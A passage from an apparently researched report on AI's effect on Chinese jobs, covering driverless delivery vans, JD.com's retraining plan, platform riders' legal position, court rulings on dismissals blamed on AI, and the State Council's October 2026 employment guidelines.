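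Couriers would still walk between buildings and wait for lifts, so the saving would be smaller. Demand is also growing. China's couriers handled 180.74 billion parcels in the first 11 months of 2025, 14.9% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's express delivery sector posts double-digit growth in first 11 months* (2026). If volume kept rising at that rate, it would be almost nine years before there was again enough work for ten couriers. Companies might never need to dismiss anyone if they introduced the vans gradually, but they would have far too many couriers if they did so within two or three years.

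At one JD.com depot in Shenzhen, the effect so far has been on working hours. Since night driving began, the van there has made five trips a day, up from three. Zhang Yi, who runs the depot, said that staff used to rush to unload and sort parcels from 6 a.m. Now the parcels arrive at night and the night shift sorts them, so couriers can leave as soon as they come in. Customers receive their parcels half a day earlier on average.

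### The share of parcels that vans carry

The Xinhua figure equals about 541 million parcels a day. If all 55,000 vans carried 2,000 parcels every day, they would move 110 million, or 20% of the total. The real share is certainly much lower, because many vans carry groceries, laundry or factory parts, and many make few trips.

SF Intra-city, a large same-day delivery company, has more than 1,000 vans in 116 cities, and together they make just over 50,000 trips a month, according to 中华网's *无人配送车加速走向规模化* (2026), a promotional article. That is fewer than two trips per van per day. If a van moves 2,000 parcels in five trips, it would move 800 in two, and at SF's actual rate the national fleet would carry about 7% of parcels.

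Shenzhen's own count suggests an even lower figure. The city recorded 3.384 million driverless deliveries in October 2026, or about 109,000 a day. Shenzhen has roughly 1.3% of China's population, and if it received only that share of the country's parcels, it would handle about 7 million a day. Driverless vehicles would then have carried about 1.6% of them, even though Shenzhen restricts the vans less than most cities do. The national share is therefore probably a few per cent at most, and a person still did the last part of the delivery for nearly all the parcels the vehicles carried.

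Few jobs are at stake so far. Even if each of the 55,000 vans had replaced one courier, the loss would equal about 1.3% of couriers, and a single year's growth in parcels would have offset it many times over. Drivers who shuttle between depots are more likely to lose work first than couriers who carry parcels to customers' doors.

### JD.com's plan to retrain 700,000 people

On 21 June 2026, at a business forum in Shenzhen, Liu said that couriers would "sooner or later" become unnecessary, but that he did not want the company's 700,000 "brothers" to go without jobs. The Next Web's *JD.com says robots will replace its 700,000 couriers* noted that he gave no date. He also announced the Nirvana Plan, under which about 120 schools will teach the workers skills such as robot maintenance.

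The 700,000 include warehouse workers and parcel sorters as well as couriers, and make up most of JD.com's staff, according to Workers' Daily's *当未来机器人送货时，蓝领工人何去何从？* (2026). The newspaper, which belongs to China's official trade union federation, pointed out that JD.com had not disclosed how long the training would last, what certificate it would lead to or what the trainees would earn meanwhile. It also doubted whether robot repair would create enough jobs.

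In *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying wrote that maintenance work could absorb only about 10,000 of the 700,000. Zhang gives no source, but the figure matches a JD.com recruitment plan from 15 April, two months before Liu's speech. CnTechPost's *JD.com launches 'robot ambulance' service to support booming humanoid market* (2026) reported at the time that the company wanted to hire more than 10,000 people to repair humanoid and four-legged robots. Workers' Daily gives the same number, to be hired over three years. JD.com planned to recruit these workers for one new service, and nobody appears to have calculated 10,000 as a limit on repair jobs.

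JD.com has since given a larger figure. In its 24 August statement, *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026), the company said it would support the creation of more than 100,000 jobs for robot service engineers within five years, alongside repair services in more than 100 countries. Some of those jobs may therefore be abroad, and "support the creation of" could include jobs at other firms.

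If JD.com's own workers get all the repair jobs, 10,000 jobs would employ one in 70 of them and leave 690,000 without a place, while 100,000 jobs would employ one in seven and leave out 600,000. Couriers will also face competition for these jobs. In March 2026, JD.com and a Beijing college started a two-year robotics course for 21 students, who can go straight to jobs at the company if they pass, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Targeted Education Program for Embodied Intelligence Robots Launched* (2026).

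More robots will need more repairs, so the number of technician jobs could grow beyond 100,000. But robots save labour only if maintaining them takes fewer hours than the work they replace. JD Logistics plans to buy 4.1 million machines, which is 41 for each of 100,000 technicians, or about six for each of 700,000. If the machines broke down often enough to occupy 700,000 technicians, they would be a poor investment.

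The repair service also serves a different market from the one that threatens couriers. Workers' Daily cites a forecast that Chinese sales of humanoid robots will reach about 28,000 in 2026. Ten thousand technicians would be more than one for every three of those robots, although JD.com needs people in many cities to keep its promise to arrive within two hours. The delivery vans in Juye come with five years of repairs from the manufacturer, so a courier who loses a route to one could not expect work repairing it.

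Training has begun on a very small scale. 凤凰网's *京东快递员转型机器人维修 未来5年将创造超10万个相关岗位* (2026), citing JD Logistics, reported that a few dozen couriers, warehouse workers and quality inspectors trained full-time for several weeks at a JD.com centre in Zhuozhou, near Beijing. Those who passed have started work as repair engineers. This is evidence that some frontline workers can make the change, though the first group probably included some of the keenest. If all 120 schools taught a class of 50 every two months, they would train 36,000 people a year and need more than 19 years to reach all 700,000.

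The others might not have to leave. Winearls, in European Business Magazine, reports that Liu had promised in an internal speech some weeks earlier not to dismiss any frontline worker replaced by machines. JD.com could keep that promise and still reduce its workforce by not replacing people who leave. If 10% of the 700,000 left each year, it would have about 287,000 fewer jobs after five years. In a December 2024 survey cited by iResearch, at least a fifth of couriers left their jobs in an average month. JD.com's turnover may be much lower, but across the industry a hiring freeze would cut jobs very quickly.

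Some workers could move to other services. JD.com is encouraging staff to qualify as nannies, nutritionists and car mechanics. The company told The Beijing News that it had helped several thousand customer service staff into new roles over about two years. One of them, Yuchen, had answered customers' questions for almost ten years and now uses that experience to correct the answers of the company's chatbot. Couriers who become mechanics could use very little of what they know about their routes, such as which gate is open and which customer is out in the mornings.

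The best result for most couriers would be to keep delivering to the door while the vans drive themselves. A few may find better jobs. Luo Xikun was a Meituan rider until five years ago, when he was chosen from more than a thousand riders to become a drone pilot. He surveys and tests new flight routes, and has worked on 30 or 40 of them in 2026. He is proud of the job, but because one person can prepare that many routes in a year, the work does not need many people.

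### Software that manages riders

The AI that matters most to food delivery riders in 2026 is probably the software behind the delivery apps on their phones, which chooses a rider for each order, combines orders into one trip and sets the delivery time. Riders keep their work, but the software influences how fast they have to go and how much they earn.

Suppose a rider earns 20 yuan an hour by delivering four orders at 5 yuan each. If better software groups nearby orders so that he can deliver five, he earns 25 yuan at the same fee, but still only 20 if the platform cuts the fee to 4 yuan. He may also have to hurry, because software that learns from past trips can set delivery times based on the speed of riders who ran red lights.

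Such software can also reduce the number of riders a city needs. If each rider delivers five orders an hour instead of four, the city needs a fifth fewer riders for the same number of orders. This effect is less visible than that of driverless vans, but it could be larger.

AI would also lower riders' incomes if people it displaced from other occupations took up delivery work. If 1,000 riders share 30,000 orders a day at 5 yuan each, each rider earns 150 yuan a day. If 200 people who lost office jobs to AI join them and the number of orders stays the same, each rider earns 125 yuan, a sixth less.

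It is unclear how often this happens, because the total number of food riders does not show what they did before. The programmer Fei turned to making videos, the translator Lin Feng to teaching, and the actor Xu Peng to selling vegetables. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that delivery is one of several kinds of work people turn to.

The evidence on pay is also limited. The survey from December 2024 put couriers' average income at 6,124 yuan a month and found that 54% of them were satisfied with their pay, compared with 64% of food riders. Most of the vans arrived later, so the survey is a useful baseline, but a single survey cannot show a trend. Parcel companies also had a reason unrelated to AI to hold down couriers' pay. In the first 11 months of 2025, their revenue grew by 7.1% while the number of parcels grew by 14.9%, so they earned about 7% less per parcel.

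### Work without a labour contract

China's Labour Contract Law protects people who have an employment relationship with a company, which usually means that the company directs their work, sets rules and pays them a wage. Platforms argue that riders who log in when they like and can refuse orders have no such relationship. Other riders work fixed shifts for a local contractor, which may hire them through another firm, so it can be hard to establish who employs them. A rider can still go to court, but has to prove that the company controls the work closely enough to make it an employer.

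Most riders therefore lack the protections that a programmer such as Fei could try to claim. If drones took over half of a rider's orders, he would earn less, but the platform would not have to dismiss him, give notice or pay severance. He would probably not qualify for unemployment benefit either, because claimants need a full year of contributions from themselves and an employer, according to The Beijing News. JD.com's couriers are in a stronger position if they are employees, because the company would have to end their contracts.

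The government has begun to fill part of this gap with occupational injury insurance, which covers platform workers who get hurt on the job even if they have no labour contract. Several provinces started pilots in 2022. Jilin, in the north-east, began its own on 1 July 2026, covering 25 platform companies in ride-hailing, instant delivery and local freight.

A rider in the Jilin scheme who breaks a leg while delivering a meal can claim for the injury, which is valuable protection in a job that involves riding through traffic under time pressure. But The Beijing News stresses that the scheme is not equivalent to an employee's full social insurance. The scheme does not compensate riders who lose orders to machines, or whose fees fall because too many others have joined the platform.

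## Court rulings on workers dismissed because of AI

A Chinese company needs a legal ground to dismiss someone with a labour contract. Several companies that gave an employee's work to AI have cited Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal after a major change in "objective circumstances". Arbitrators and judges in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou rejected that argument in cases that the authorities published between December 2025 and June 2026. The workers won compensation but did not get their jobs back.

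### What Article 40(3) requires

An employer can use this article only if the circumstances on which the two sides based the contract have changed so much that they can no longer carry it out. The employer must also have discussed changes to the contract with the employee and failed to agree. It must then give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay (English text in China Justice Observer, 2012).

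The employer also owes severance of one month's average pay for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's pay. For high earners, the law limits the monthly amount to three times the local average wage and the number of years to 12. If the dismissal is unlawful, the employee can ask to keep the job or take double the severance.

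The article does not specify whether a company's own decision to adopt AI is an "objective" change. Under an old labour ministry interpretation that courts still consult, the term covers relocations, mergers and transfers of assets as well as natural disasters and similar events. Companies often choose to move or merge, so an employer could argue that adopting AI also counts.

That argument is now very hard to make in Beijing. Joint guidance from the Beijing High People's Court and the city's labour arbitration commission (2024) defines a major change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract. The change must also prevent them from carrying out the main terms, or make doing so clearly unfair, for instance because of excessive cost. A relocation normally counts only if a change in law or policy caused it.

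### The map data collector in Beijing

Liu had collected map data manually for a Beijing technology company since 1 July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to AI-led automated collection and closed his department. It dismissed him on 26 December 2024, citing Article 40(3). Liu won at arbitration, and the company then lost in two courts, according to *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026) by L&E Global, an alliance of employment law firms. Stephen G. puts the award at 791,815 yuan. The city's human resources bureau published the case on 26 December 2025.

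The arbitrators found that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive, so the change was neither unforeseeable nor beyond its control. They said that by dismissing Liu, the company had passed an ordinary business risk on to him. The appeal court added that any company should expect markets and technology to change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the company also failed to prove that it had discussed a new contract with Liu, which the article requires in any case.

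The argument about foreseeability is debatable. Few people in 2009 would have predicted that AI could do Liu's job 15 years later, and a mapping company whose competitors use AI may have little choice but to use it too. Fairness is a better reason for the ruling. Lu Jingbo, a lawyer and legal expert for China's official trade union federation, argued in remarks carried by CGTN (2026) that companies upset the balance of interests if they take all the gains from new technology and leave workers to bear the costs. On this view, the employer that benefits from the technology should pay, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

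### The quality supervisor in Hangzhou

Zhou joined a financial technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 and earned 25,000 yuan a month. He supervised the quality of a language model's answers, which included filtering out illegal content and breaches of privacy. In early 2025 the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him, citing reorganisation and a reduced need for staff.

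Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company believed AI could do his checking, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. He won the arbitration. The company sued in August 2025, lost in the Yuhang District Court and appealed. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling and published the case on 28 April 2026, according to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026).

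Pak (2026) reported in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that the intermediate court found the company had not been shrinking or in difficulty. Judge Shi Guoqiang concluded that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. The company had not shown that the contract was impossible to carry out, and a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. The court advised employers to train people for more skilled work before considering a sideways transfer, and to pay any extra costs of a transfer, such as those of a longer commute.

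The sums in Zhou's case are hard to reconcile. The company offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), a Xinhua report published by the Hangzhou government. Sixth Tone reported that the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan. Zhou had gone to arbitration to get more, so this was probably on top of money he had already received, though neither report says so. Both figures are well above what the standard formula would give. He had worked there for less than three years on a salary of 25,000 yuan, so double severance would have been at most 150,000 yuan. Sixth Tone says the award also covered "related losses", which may explain part of the difference.

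### The graphic designer in Guangzhou

Wei had worked for a technology company in Guangzhou for more than three years when it reorganised, abolished his post and created a new one responsible for whole design projects. The company argued that AI could do his old work. It dismissed him under Article 40(3) and paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice, according to 南方都市报's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026). The Nansha District Court awarded him about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award. The Intermediate Court made the case public in June 2026.

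The published accounts do not give the date of Wei's dismissal. Sixth Tone mentions a 2024 Guangzhou ruling in favour of a graphic designer whose employer had adopted AI programs such as Midjourney, but it is unclear whether this was Wei's case.

The new post counted against the company because it showed that the company still needed designers. The company said it had offered Wei the new job in conversation, but it could document only discussions about severance. It also had no evidence that it had trained him or that he could not have done the new work.

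In Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026), Judge Chen Shiyuan said AI could count as a major change in some cases. This depends on whether AI has replaced a particular kind of job in a particular industry in a way that the employer could neither foresee nor reasonably control. The job's function must also have disappeared for good, with no realistic way to keep the employee through training or a transfer.

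### Where the courts agree and differ

In his commentary on Huxiu, Zhang Ying finds the same reasoning in all three cases. Adopting AI is a business decision, so the employer bears the risk. Before dismissing anyone, the employer should be able to prove that the job is permanently gone, that it tried training and transfers, and that it made the employee a reasonable offer.

This test is a useful guide for employers, but meeting it might not be enough everywhere. The Beijing ruling implies that a company's own decision can never be an "objective" change. If so, a dismissal under Article 40(3) is unlawful even if the company trained the employee and offered a good transfer. Under Chen's approach in Guangzhou, the company could still win in an extreme case.

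Courts in Shanghai have been more lenient toward employers. A retail company there introduced a business management system across its shops in 2016, which greatly reduced the manual work of an analyst named Gui. In January 2017 it abolished his post and repeatedly offered him a store management job with training and the same rank and pay. He refused, and the company dismissed him that May. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court found the dismissal lawful, according to L&E Global's *Shanghai Court Upholds Legitimate Termination After AI-Driven Job Change* (2026). The court accepted that the system had reduced the company's need for his work and that this was a major change.

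Despite that title, the system was ordinary business software, and the dismissal came years before ChatGPT. A Shanghai court might treat AI differently now. But the case shows how much a proper offer can matter, since Gui would have kept his pay while Zhou would have lost 40% of his. CBL Translations, a legal services firm, also describes Beijing as strict and Shanghai as lenient, with Guangdong in between.

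The court in Yantai, a city in the eastern province of Shandong, asked for proof that technology had caused the job loss. Kang had been a cashier in a company's finance department since 2015. In September 2024 the company said its new financial system made the post unnecessary. *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), published in November by the local news site 水母网, explains that the company's contracts and resolutions showed how it had made the decision, but not that the system had made it necessary to abolish the post. Other finance staff were still working as before.

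The company's records also showed that it had judged Kang unsuitable for its vacancies before the talks began, and during the talks it said it would not transfer Kang. Its trade union had objected to the dismissal in writing. The court ordered the company to pay Kang another 78,000 yuan.

### How much weight the rulings carry

Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions. The Supreme People's Court publishes a small number of "guiding cases" that lower courts are expected to consult, but the Hangzhou case is only a "typical" case, chosen by a city court as a good example. *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, says this label marks the ruling as a model for future cases. Judges in another province can still rule differently, though they would probably avoid contradicting a widely praised ruling without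 a good reason.

The Beijing decision has more authority because it applies guidance that the city's highest court sent to all lower courts. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that arbitrators in the city would use the case as a reference and that it could influence other provinces, especially in the north.

The published cases do not reliably show how often workers win. The Hangzhou court released Zhou's case just before International Workers' Day, in a collection of cases about protecting AI companies and their workers. Officials who want to reassure the public have little reason to publicise a case that the employer won. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, almost 62% more than in 2024, and reported that a growing number involved AI and big data. They did not publish the number of AI cases or the share that workers won.

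Reports on the rulings also exaggerate their scope. The companies had to pay compensation, and the employees left, but the New York Times wrote that the courts had made employers responsible for keeping workers on the payroll even if AI had made their jobs redundant. An employee can ask for the job back instead of compensation. The Beijing guidance tells judges to grant this in most cases, even if someone else has taken over the post, but it does not mention posts that software has taken over.

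### What an unlawful dismissal costs

The financial penalty depends mainly on length of service. Liu had worked for his employer for almost 15 and a half years, so ordinary severance would have been 15.5 months' pay and double severance 31 months' pay. If his award of 791,815 yuan was all double severance, he earned about 25,500 yuan a month. At that salary, a lawful dismissal with an extra month's pay in place of notice would have cost the company about 421,000 yuan, about 370,000 yuan less than the award.

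Wei's employer had already paid 41,000 yuan, roughly what a lawful dismissal would have cost. After it lost, the total rose to about 76,000 yuan. Losing therefore cost the company only about four months of Wei's pay, plus its legal expenses.

For a very new employee, the penalty can disappear. Someone with exactly one year's service would receive two months' pay after a lawful dismissal without notice: one month's severance and one month in place of notice. Double severance for an unlawful dismissal is also two months' pay, so the employee would gain from winning only if the court let them keep the notice money too. These rules therefore offer the least protection to young workers, who are also losing the most vacancies.

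An employer also knows that many employees will not sue. Suppose it dismisses ten designers on Wei's terms, and two of them go to arbitration and win 35,000 yuan each. The extra cost is 70,000 yuan, or 7,000 yuan per designer dismissed, less than a month of Wei's pay. Training all ten for other work could easily cost more.

Even the larger awards may not deter a company that expects to save on wages for years. Zhou's 260,000 yuan equals a little over ten months of his salary. If the company also paid the 311,695 yuan, the total would be about 23 months' salary. Unless the AI is expensive to run, the company would recover that within a few years. Zhou was 35, and according to Zhang Ying he spent more than a year without finding a comparable job.

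### Legal routes to the same job cuts

The law expressly allows some redundancies that result from new technology. Under Article 41, a company can cut 20 or more jobs, or at least a tenth of its workforce, after a "major technological updating". It must first try to change the employees' contracts. It must also give the union or the staff 30 days' notice, listen to their views and report the plan to the labour authorities. It should prioritise keeping people with long or open-ended contracts and people who are their family's only earner.

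A company that follows these steps pays ordinary severance, so it may find it easier to justify replacing 20 people with AI than replacing one. The published rulings do not address this route. In *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, Workers' Daily interviewed a data developer, Mr Jiang, whose finance-industry employer had announced that it would dismiss half of his department because AI could do most of the work. If the department is big enough and the company follows the procedure, the cuts could be lawful.

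Employers can also pay people to leave. An employee who agrees to end the contract at the company's request receives at least ordinary severance, and the company doesn't have to prove anything about AI. Under the Beijing guidance, someone who voluntarily signed such a settlement and received the money usually cannot reopen it unless the terms are clearly unbalanced. Some employees will be glad to accept, particularly if the company offers more than the minimum, but others may sign because they don't know they could win twice the ordinary severance.

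Instead of dismissing an employee on a first fixed-term contract, a company can let the contract expire and pay ordinary severance. After a second contract, an employee in Beijing normally has the right to a permanent one, so the rules again favour long-serving employees.

Zhang Ying's example of a team that shrinks from ten people to three shows how a company can combine these methods. If the company dismissed the other seven by claiming that AI had abolished their posts, the three remaining employees would be evidence against it, as the finance staff were in Yantai. But if two resigned, two reached the end of their contracts and three accepted settlements, the company would have cut 70% of the team without an unlawful dismissal.

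Limiting how many workers a company can replace would address this problem more directly than restricting its reasons for dismissing them. According to Stephen G., Lü Guoquan, a senior official at the trade union federation, has cited foreign practices that China could adopt, including a ban on replacing more than 30% of the workers in a single position. In a team of ten, that would protect seven jobs instead of three, although a company could probably get around it by changing job titles.

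None of these rules protects freelancers such as the subtitle translator Lin Feng, or graduates who missed out on a job because a company froze recruitment.

### Whether the law punishes honesty

The rulings give employers a reason to blame poor performance or a reorganisation instead of AI. Zhang Ying argues that this puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because courts examine the reason a company gives for a dismissal more closely than whether AI has replaced the employee.

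But employers do not always win by giving a different reason for the dismissal. Zhou's employer cited reorganisation and still lost once the real reason emerged. Wei's employer had reorganised its design team, and the court treated this as another business decision. Poor performance is also hard to prove, because an employer has to show that the employee could not do the job, received training or a different post, and still could not do the work.

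Employers that admit using AI can lawfully offer a similar job at the same pay, negotiate a settlement or, for larger cuts, use Article 41. The courts penalised companies for dismissing people without a proper ground or a genuine attempt to keep them, not for admitting that they used AI. The Yantai company lost partly because it could not show that its new system had made Kang's post unnecessary, so fuller records might have helped it. The government's October 2026 guidelines also encourage advance notice and help with transfers, which a company can provide only if it is open about its plans.

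These replies work best when an employee brings a case. Zhou discovered the real reason for his dismissal because he went to arbitration, which is compulsory before a labour dispute can go to court. If he had taken the money and left, his employer's explanation would have gone unchallenged. Zhang Ying's criticism is therefore largely right about the many workers who never challenge a dismissal.

Enforcement is the weak point of Chinese labour law more generally. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Guang Li, an employment lawyer at Taylor Wessing, said the law is in some ways more protective than Germany's, but Eli Friedman, who studies work at Cornell University, said the state lacks the capacity and "frankly, the interest" to enforce it rigorously. Publicity may help a little. Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, told The New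 York Times that people had become far more willing to use the law since Zhou's case.

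## The State Council's October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese government published guidelines on limiting job losses from AI while continuing to spread the technology. The State Council's General Office (2026) had completed them a week earlier, as document 29 of the year, and addressed them to provincial governments and central ministries. The title, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见*, means roughly "Opinions on adapting to AI and helping to build an employment-friendly form of development". The human resources ministry had promised such a document in January, as Li (2026) reported in *New policies seek to boost employment*.

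### The six areas

The General Office set 18 tasks in six areas. Four aim to create jobs through AI by developing AI industries, helping small companies, financing start-ups and recognising new occupations. Three concern how existing industries adopt AI. Two cover education and training, and three cover job services, including help for people whose work AI has taken over. Three deal with workers' rights, social insurance and the distribution of income. The remaining three set up monitoring, research and emergency planning. Human resources and planning offices at every level of government must coordinate the work, Xinhua reported.

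Two of the three tasks on existing industries contain most of the measures that could slow AI adoption or steer it towards different work. The third is a looser call for people and machines to work together.

| Provision | Who should act | Wording | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers | Governments and ministries | Instruction | How to measure a shortage |
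| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Governments and ministries | Instruction, "as far as possible" | Which industries, and what pace |
| Unemployment buffer period | Companies | Encouragement to explore | Length, pay, and "large-scale" use |
| Risk assessment where market access rules apply | Officials who review projects | Instruction | Size of the job losses, method, and consequences |
| Risk assessment elsewhere | Governments and ministries | Instruction, "in light of actual conditions" | Which projects |

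### Priority and caution

The General Office wants AI to go first to jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. The AI Plus Opinions of 2025 already asked for AI in such jobs, so this adds little to existing policy. The General Office adds more by telling officials to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries and to reduce the shock to workers as far as possible. Zhang Ying, in his commentary on Huxiu, takes this to mean that efficiency alone should no longer decide how fast such industries adopt AI.

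Governments can carry out these instructions only through decisions they already control, such as permits for driverless vans, subsidies for automation and orders to state-owned companies. They have no similar control over a translation agency that subscribes to a language model.

The General Office did not list the labour-intensive industries, but officials usually use the term for those such as construction, catering and clothing. Software and translation would probably not count, even though the evidence that AI has reduced work is stronger there than in construction or catering.

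The two instructions can conflict in the clothing industry, where an official could cite the guidelines either to subsidise sewing robots or to limit their use. The industry employs many people, but Lou Lingtong, who runs a robotics company in Zhejiang, told The Beijing News that it constantly needs to replace workers who retire or leave. Lou has a commercial interest in promoting robots, but Chinese factories do have trouble recruiting.

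A clothing factory with 200 machinists might lose 30 each year and find only 20 replacements. Machines that do the work of ten people would fill the gap without anyone losing a job. If the factory instead bought machines that do the work of 50, it would need only 150 machinists but still have 170 after the year's departures. It would dismiss 20 people and not hire the 20 replacements. Officials could tell the two purchases apart by comparing the number of jobs automated with the number the factory cannot fill, but the General Office did not ask for this comparison.

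### The unemployment buffer period

Under this proposal, a company that introduces AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The General Office only encouraged companies to explore the idea. It set no minimum length for the buffer and no rule on pay, and did not explain how the buffer would fit with the notice that employers already owe.

A local government could set a buffer of zero, one month, or 6 to 12 months and still follow the national guidelines. In some dismissals, the Labour Contract Law lets an employer pay an extra month's wages instead of giving notice, so the worker gets no warning. Ms Guo, the subtitle translator in Guangdong, had to negotiate her own month of job-hunting. Liu Qingfeng of iFLYTEK had proposed a grace period of 6 to 12 months.

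The cost depends heavily on when the buffer starts. Suppose a company plans to replace 20 telephone staff, who each cost 7,000 yuan a month, with a chatbot that takes six months to install and test. If the company tells them at the start, they have six months to retrain and look for work, and it pays no extra wages because it still needs them to answer calls. If it waits until the chatbot works and then grants six months, it pays 840,000 yuan for work it no longer needs. Liang Zheng, who heads an AI governance centre at Tsinghua University, similarly told The Beijing News that companies can keep more of their workers if they retrain them while introducing AI.

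Employers still have reasons not to warn staff early. Staff who know their jobs will end may leave before the chatbot is ready, and the most capable will probably find new jobs first. An early written warning also gives employees evidence that they were dismissed because of AI, and courts in several cities have refused to accept that as a lawful ground. But those courts also criticised employers for failing to offer training or a reasonable transfer. A company that had offered both during a buffer period would find it easier to negotiate a settlement. Zhang Ying advises companies to start keeping records now, including which jobs each AI project affects and proof of any training.

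A buffer does not help people whom companies decide not to hire. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told The Beijing News that AI mostly replaces individual tasks for now, and that companies may adjust by freezing recruitment.

### Employment risk assessment

The General Office asks officials to assess employment risks when they review an AI project that could cause "fairly large" job losses in a field with market access rules. These rules determine whether a company may enter a line of business and whether it needs permission. A driverless transport service that needs a permit would probably qualify. For AI projects in other fields, officials should make assessments "in light of actual conditions", which allows them to make very few.

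The rule therefore misses most of the AI use that has affected office workers. A software company that buys coding agents does not submit a project for approval, and neither does a short-drama producer that replaces its film crew with a video model. The Beijing News stressed that the guidelines do not create a new approval step for every AI project. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026), an article in Caixin, says officials must assess job risks before approving high-impact AI projects, but this is accurate only for projects that need approval.

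The General Office also did not define what counts as a large job loss or a single project. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to install automatic checkouts in 100 shops, removing five cashiers' jobs in each. The plan would presumably need an assessment if it counted as one project that removes 500 jobs, but it might not if each shop counted as a separate project.

It also did not explain what should happen when an assessment finds a serious risk, so officials could reject the project, delay it or approve it unchanged. The only follow-up the General Office requires is for the relevant departments to arrange help for workers who have to change jobs, so it evidently expects many of these projects to go ahead.

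The idea of assessing effects on employment predates the guidelines. In 2024, central Opinions on employment asked officials to consider job creation and unemployment risk when deciding on major policies and projects. The AI Plus Opinions and the June employment plan repeated the idea.

Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had tried it on 13 major projects by the end of November 2025. The developer first submits its own assessment. The county's human resources department then examines the number of jobs, how stable they are, what they pay and what protection they offer. If necessary, it brings in outside experts and other departments.

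In Tiantai, the department began planning local training after finding that the developer of a project to improve internet-connected devices would have to bring in AI data modelling specialists from elsewhere. It suspended another project, a platform for running a "virtual power plant", which uses software to coordinate many small electricity suppliers and users. The developer had trouble registering a company in the county, and the project offered too little support for local employment.

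The suspension shows that an assessment can stop a project, but it is weak evidence that assessments can prevent displacement. According to The Beijing News, the county acted because the platform would create too few jobs, among other problems, not because it would destroy existing ones. A county also has little reason to count job losses elsewhere. If a company in Tiantai hired 50 people to develop translation software that put 500 translators in other provinces out of work, the project would probably do very well in the county's assessment.

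Tiantai's procedure also begins with information from the developer, who has an interest in promising many jobs. Zhang Ying warns that assessments will miss gradual staff cuts if officials rely on what companies declare. Officials could reduce this problem by checking social insurance records a year or two after approval to see how many people the company actually employs.

### Jiangsu's minimum share of human work

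In September 2026, before the national guidelines appeared, the government of Jiangsu, a large industrial province north of Shanghai, proposed exploring a more direct limit. This was a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries, along with an unemployment buffer period and a special survey of AI's effect on jobs. The Beijing News noted that the province had not announced a percentage for the minimum. Xinhua Daily's *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (2026), a report in the province's official newspaper, described the package of 19 measures without mentioning the minimum.

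Whether such a minimum protects jobs depends on what it measures. Suppose a parcel-sorting centre with 100 workers buys machines and now needs only 20. If the province required it to keep at least half its previous workforce, 30 more people would keep their jobs. If workers had to handle half of the parcels, the remaining 20 might manage that while loading and unloading. If a person only had to supervise half of the stages, a few staff would be enough.

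Under the strict version, the sorting centre would also have to spend 180,000 yuan a month to keep 30 extra workers at 6,000 yuan each. A competitor in a neighbouring province would not have this cost, so Jiangsu could lose the centre and all its jobs. A national minimum would avoid competition between provinces, but it would hold back productivity in a country with a shrinking workforce. A temporary minimum that fell as workers retired would cost less and still protect the current staff.

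The Jiangsu government has issued a further document since October, a five-year employment plan dated 22 November and titled *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划* (2026). It lists the June national employment plan as one of its bases and repeats the national plan's instructions for officials to weigh jobs when they choose policies and investment projects.

The province went further by making employment part of its social stability risk assessments, in which Chinese officials consider whether a decision could cause public unrest. Local leaders take unrest seriously, so this may get more attention than a separate form on employment. But the assessment favours workers who are numerous and concentrated in one place. Two thousand translators who lost their work while working from home across the province would be much less visible than 2,000 dismissed factory workers, who could gather outside the factory gates.

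Jiangsu also set a numerical target for jobs, while the State Council set none for the country. By 2030 the province wants to develop at least 30 new occupations, each employing on the order of ten thousand people, and create at least 200,000 new positions. The target counts new positions without subtracting those lost, so officials could meet it even if total employment fell.

### Help for workers who lose their jobs

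The General Office asks officials to help eligible workers whose jobs AI has replaced by offering careers advice, training, job recommendations and support for starting a business. It also asks them to pay benefits in full and on time to insured people who become unemployed. Both instructions apply "according to regulations", so they add no new entitlement.

Besides having a full year of contributions, a person who claims unemployment benefit must have lost the job involuntarily, registered as unemployed and be looking for work. The scriptwriter Wang Zhicheng would probably not qualify, because he resigned after his employer dismissed about half of his colleagues. New graduates and freelancers usually lack the contributions. For those who do qualify, the insurance fund also pays for basic medical insurance. Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua, called for a social security system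 that gives people a stable income while they change jobs, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The guidelines do not guarantee such an income.

The numbers for training are much clearer, though they come from other documents. The June plan promises 10 million subsidised training places a year nationwide, according to Zhang Ying. Jiangsu plans 3 million over five years, including 1 million in AI. These figures count places rather than people, so someone who takes three courses is counted three times. They do not show how many trainees find work.

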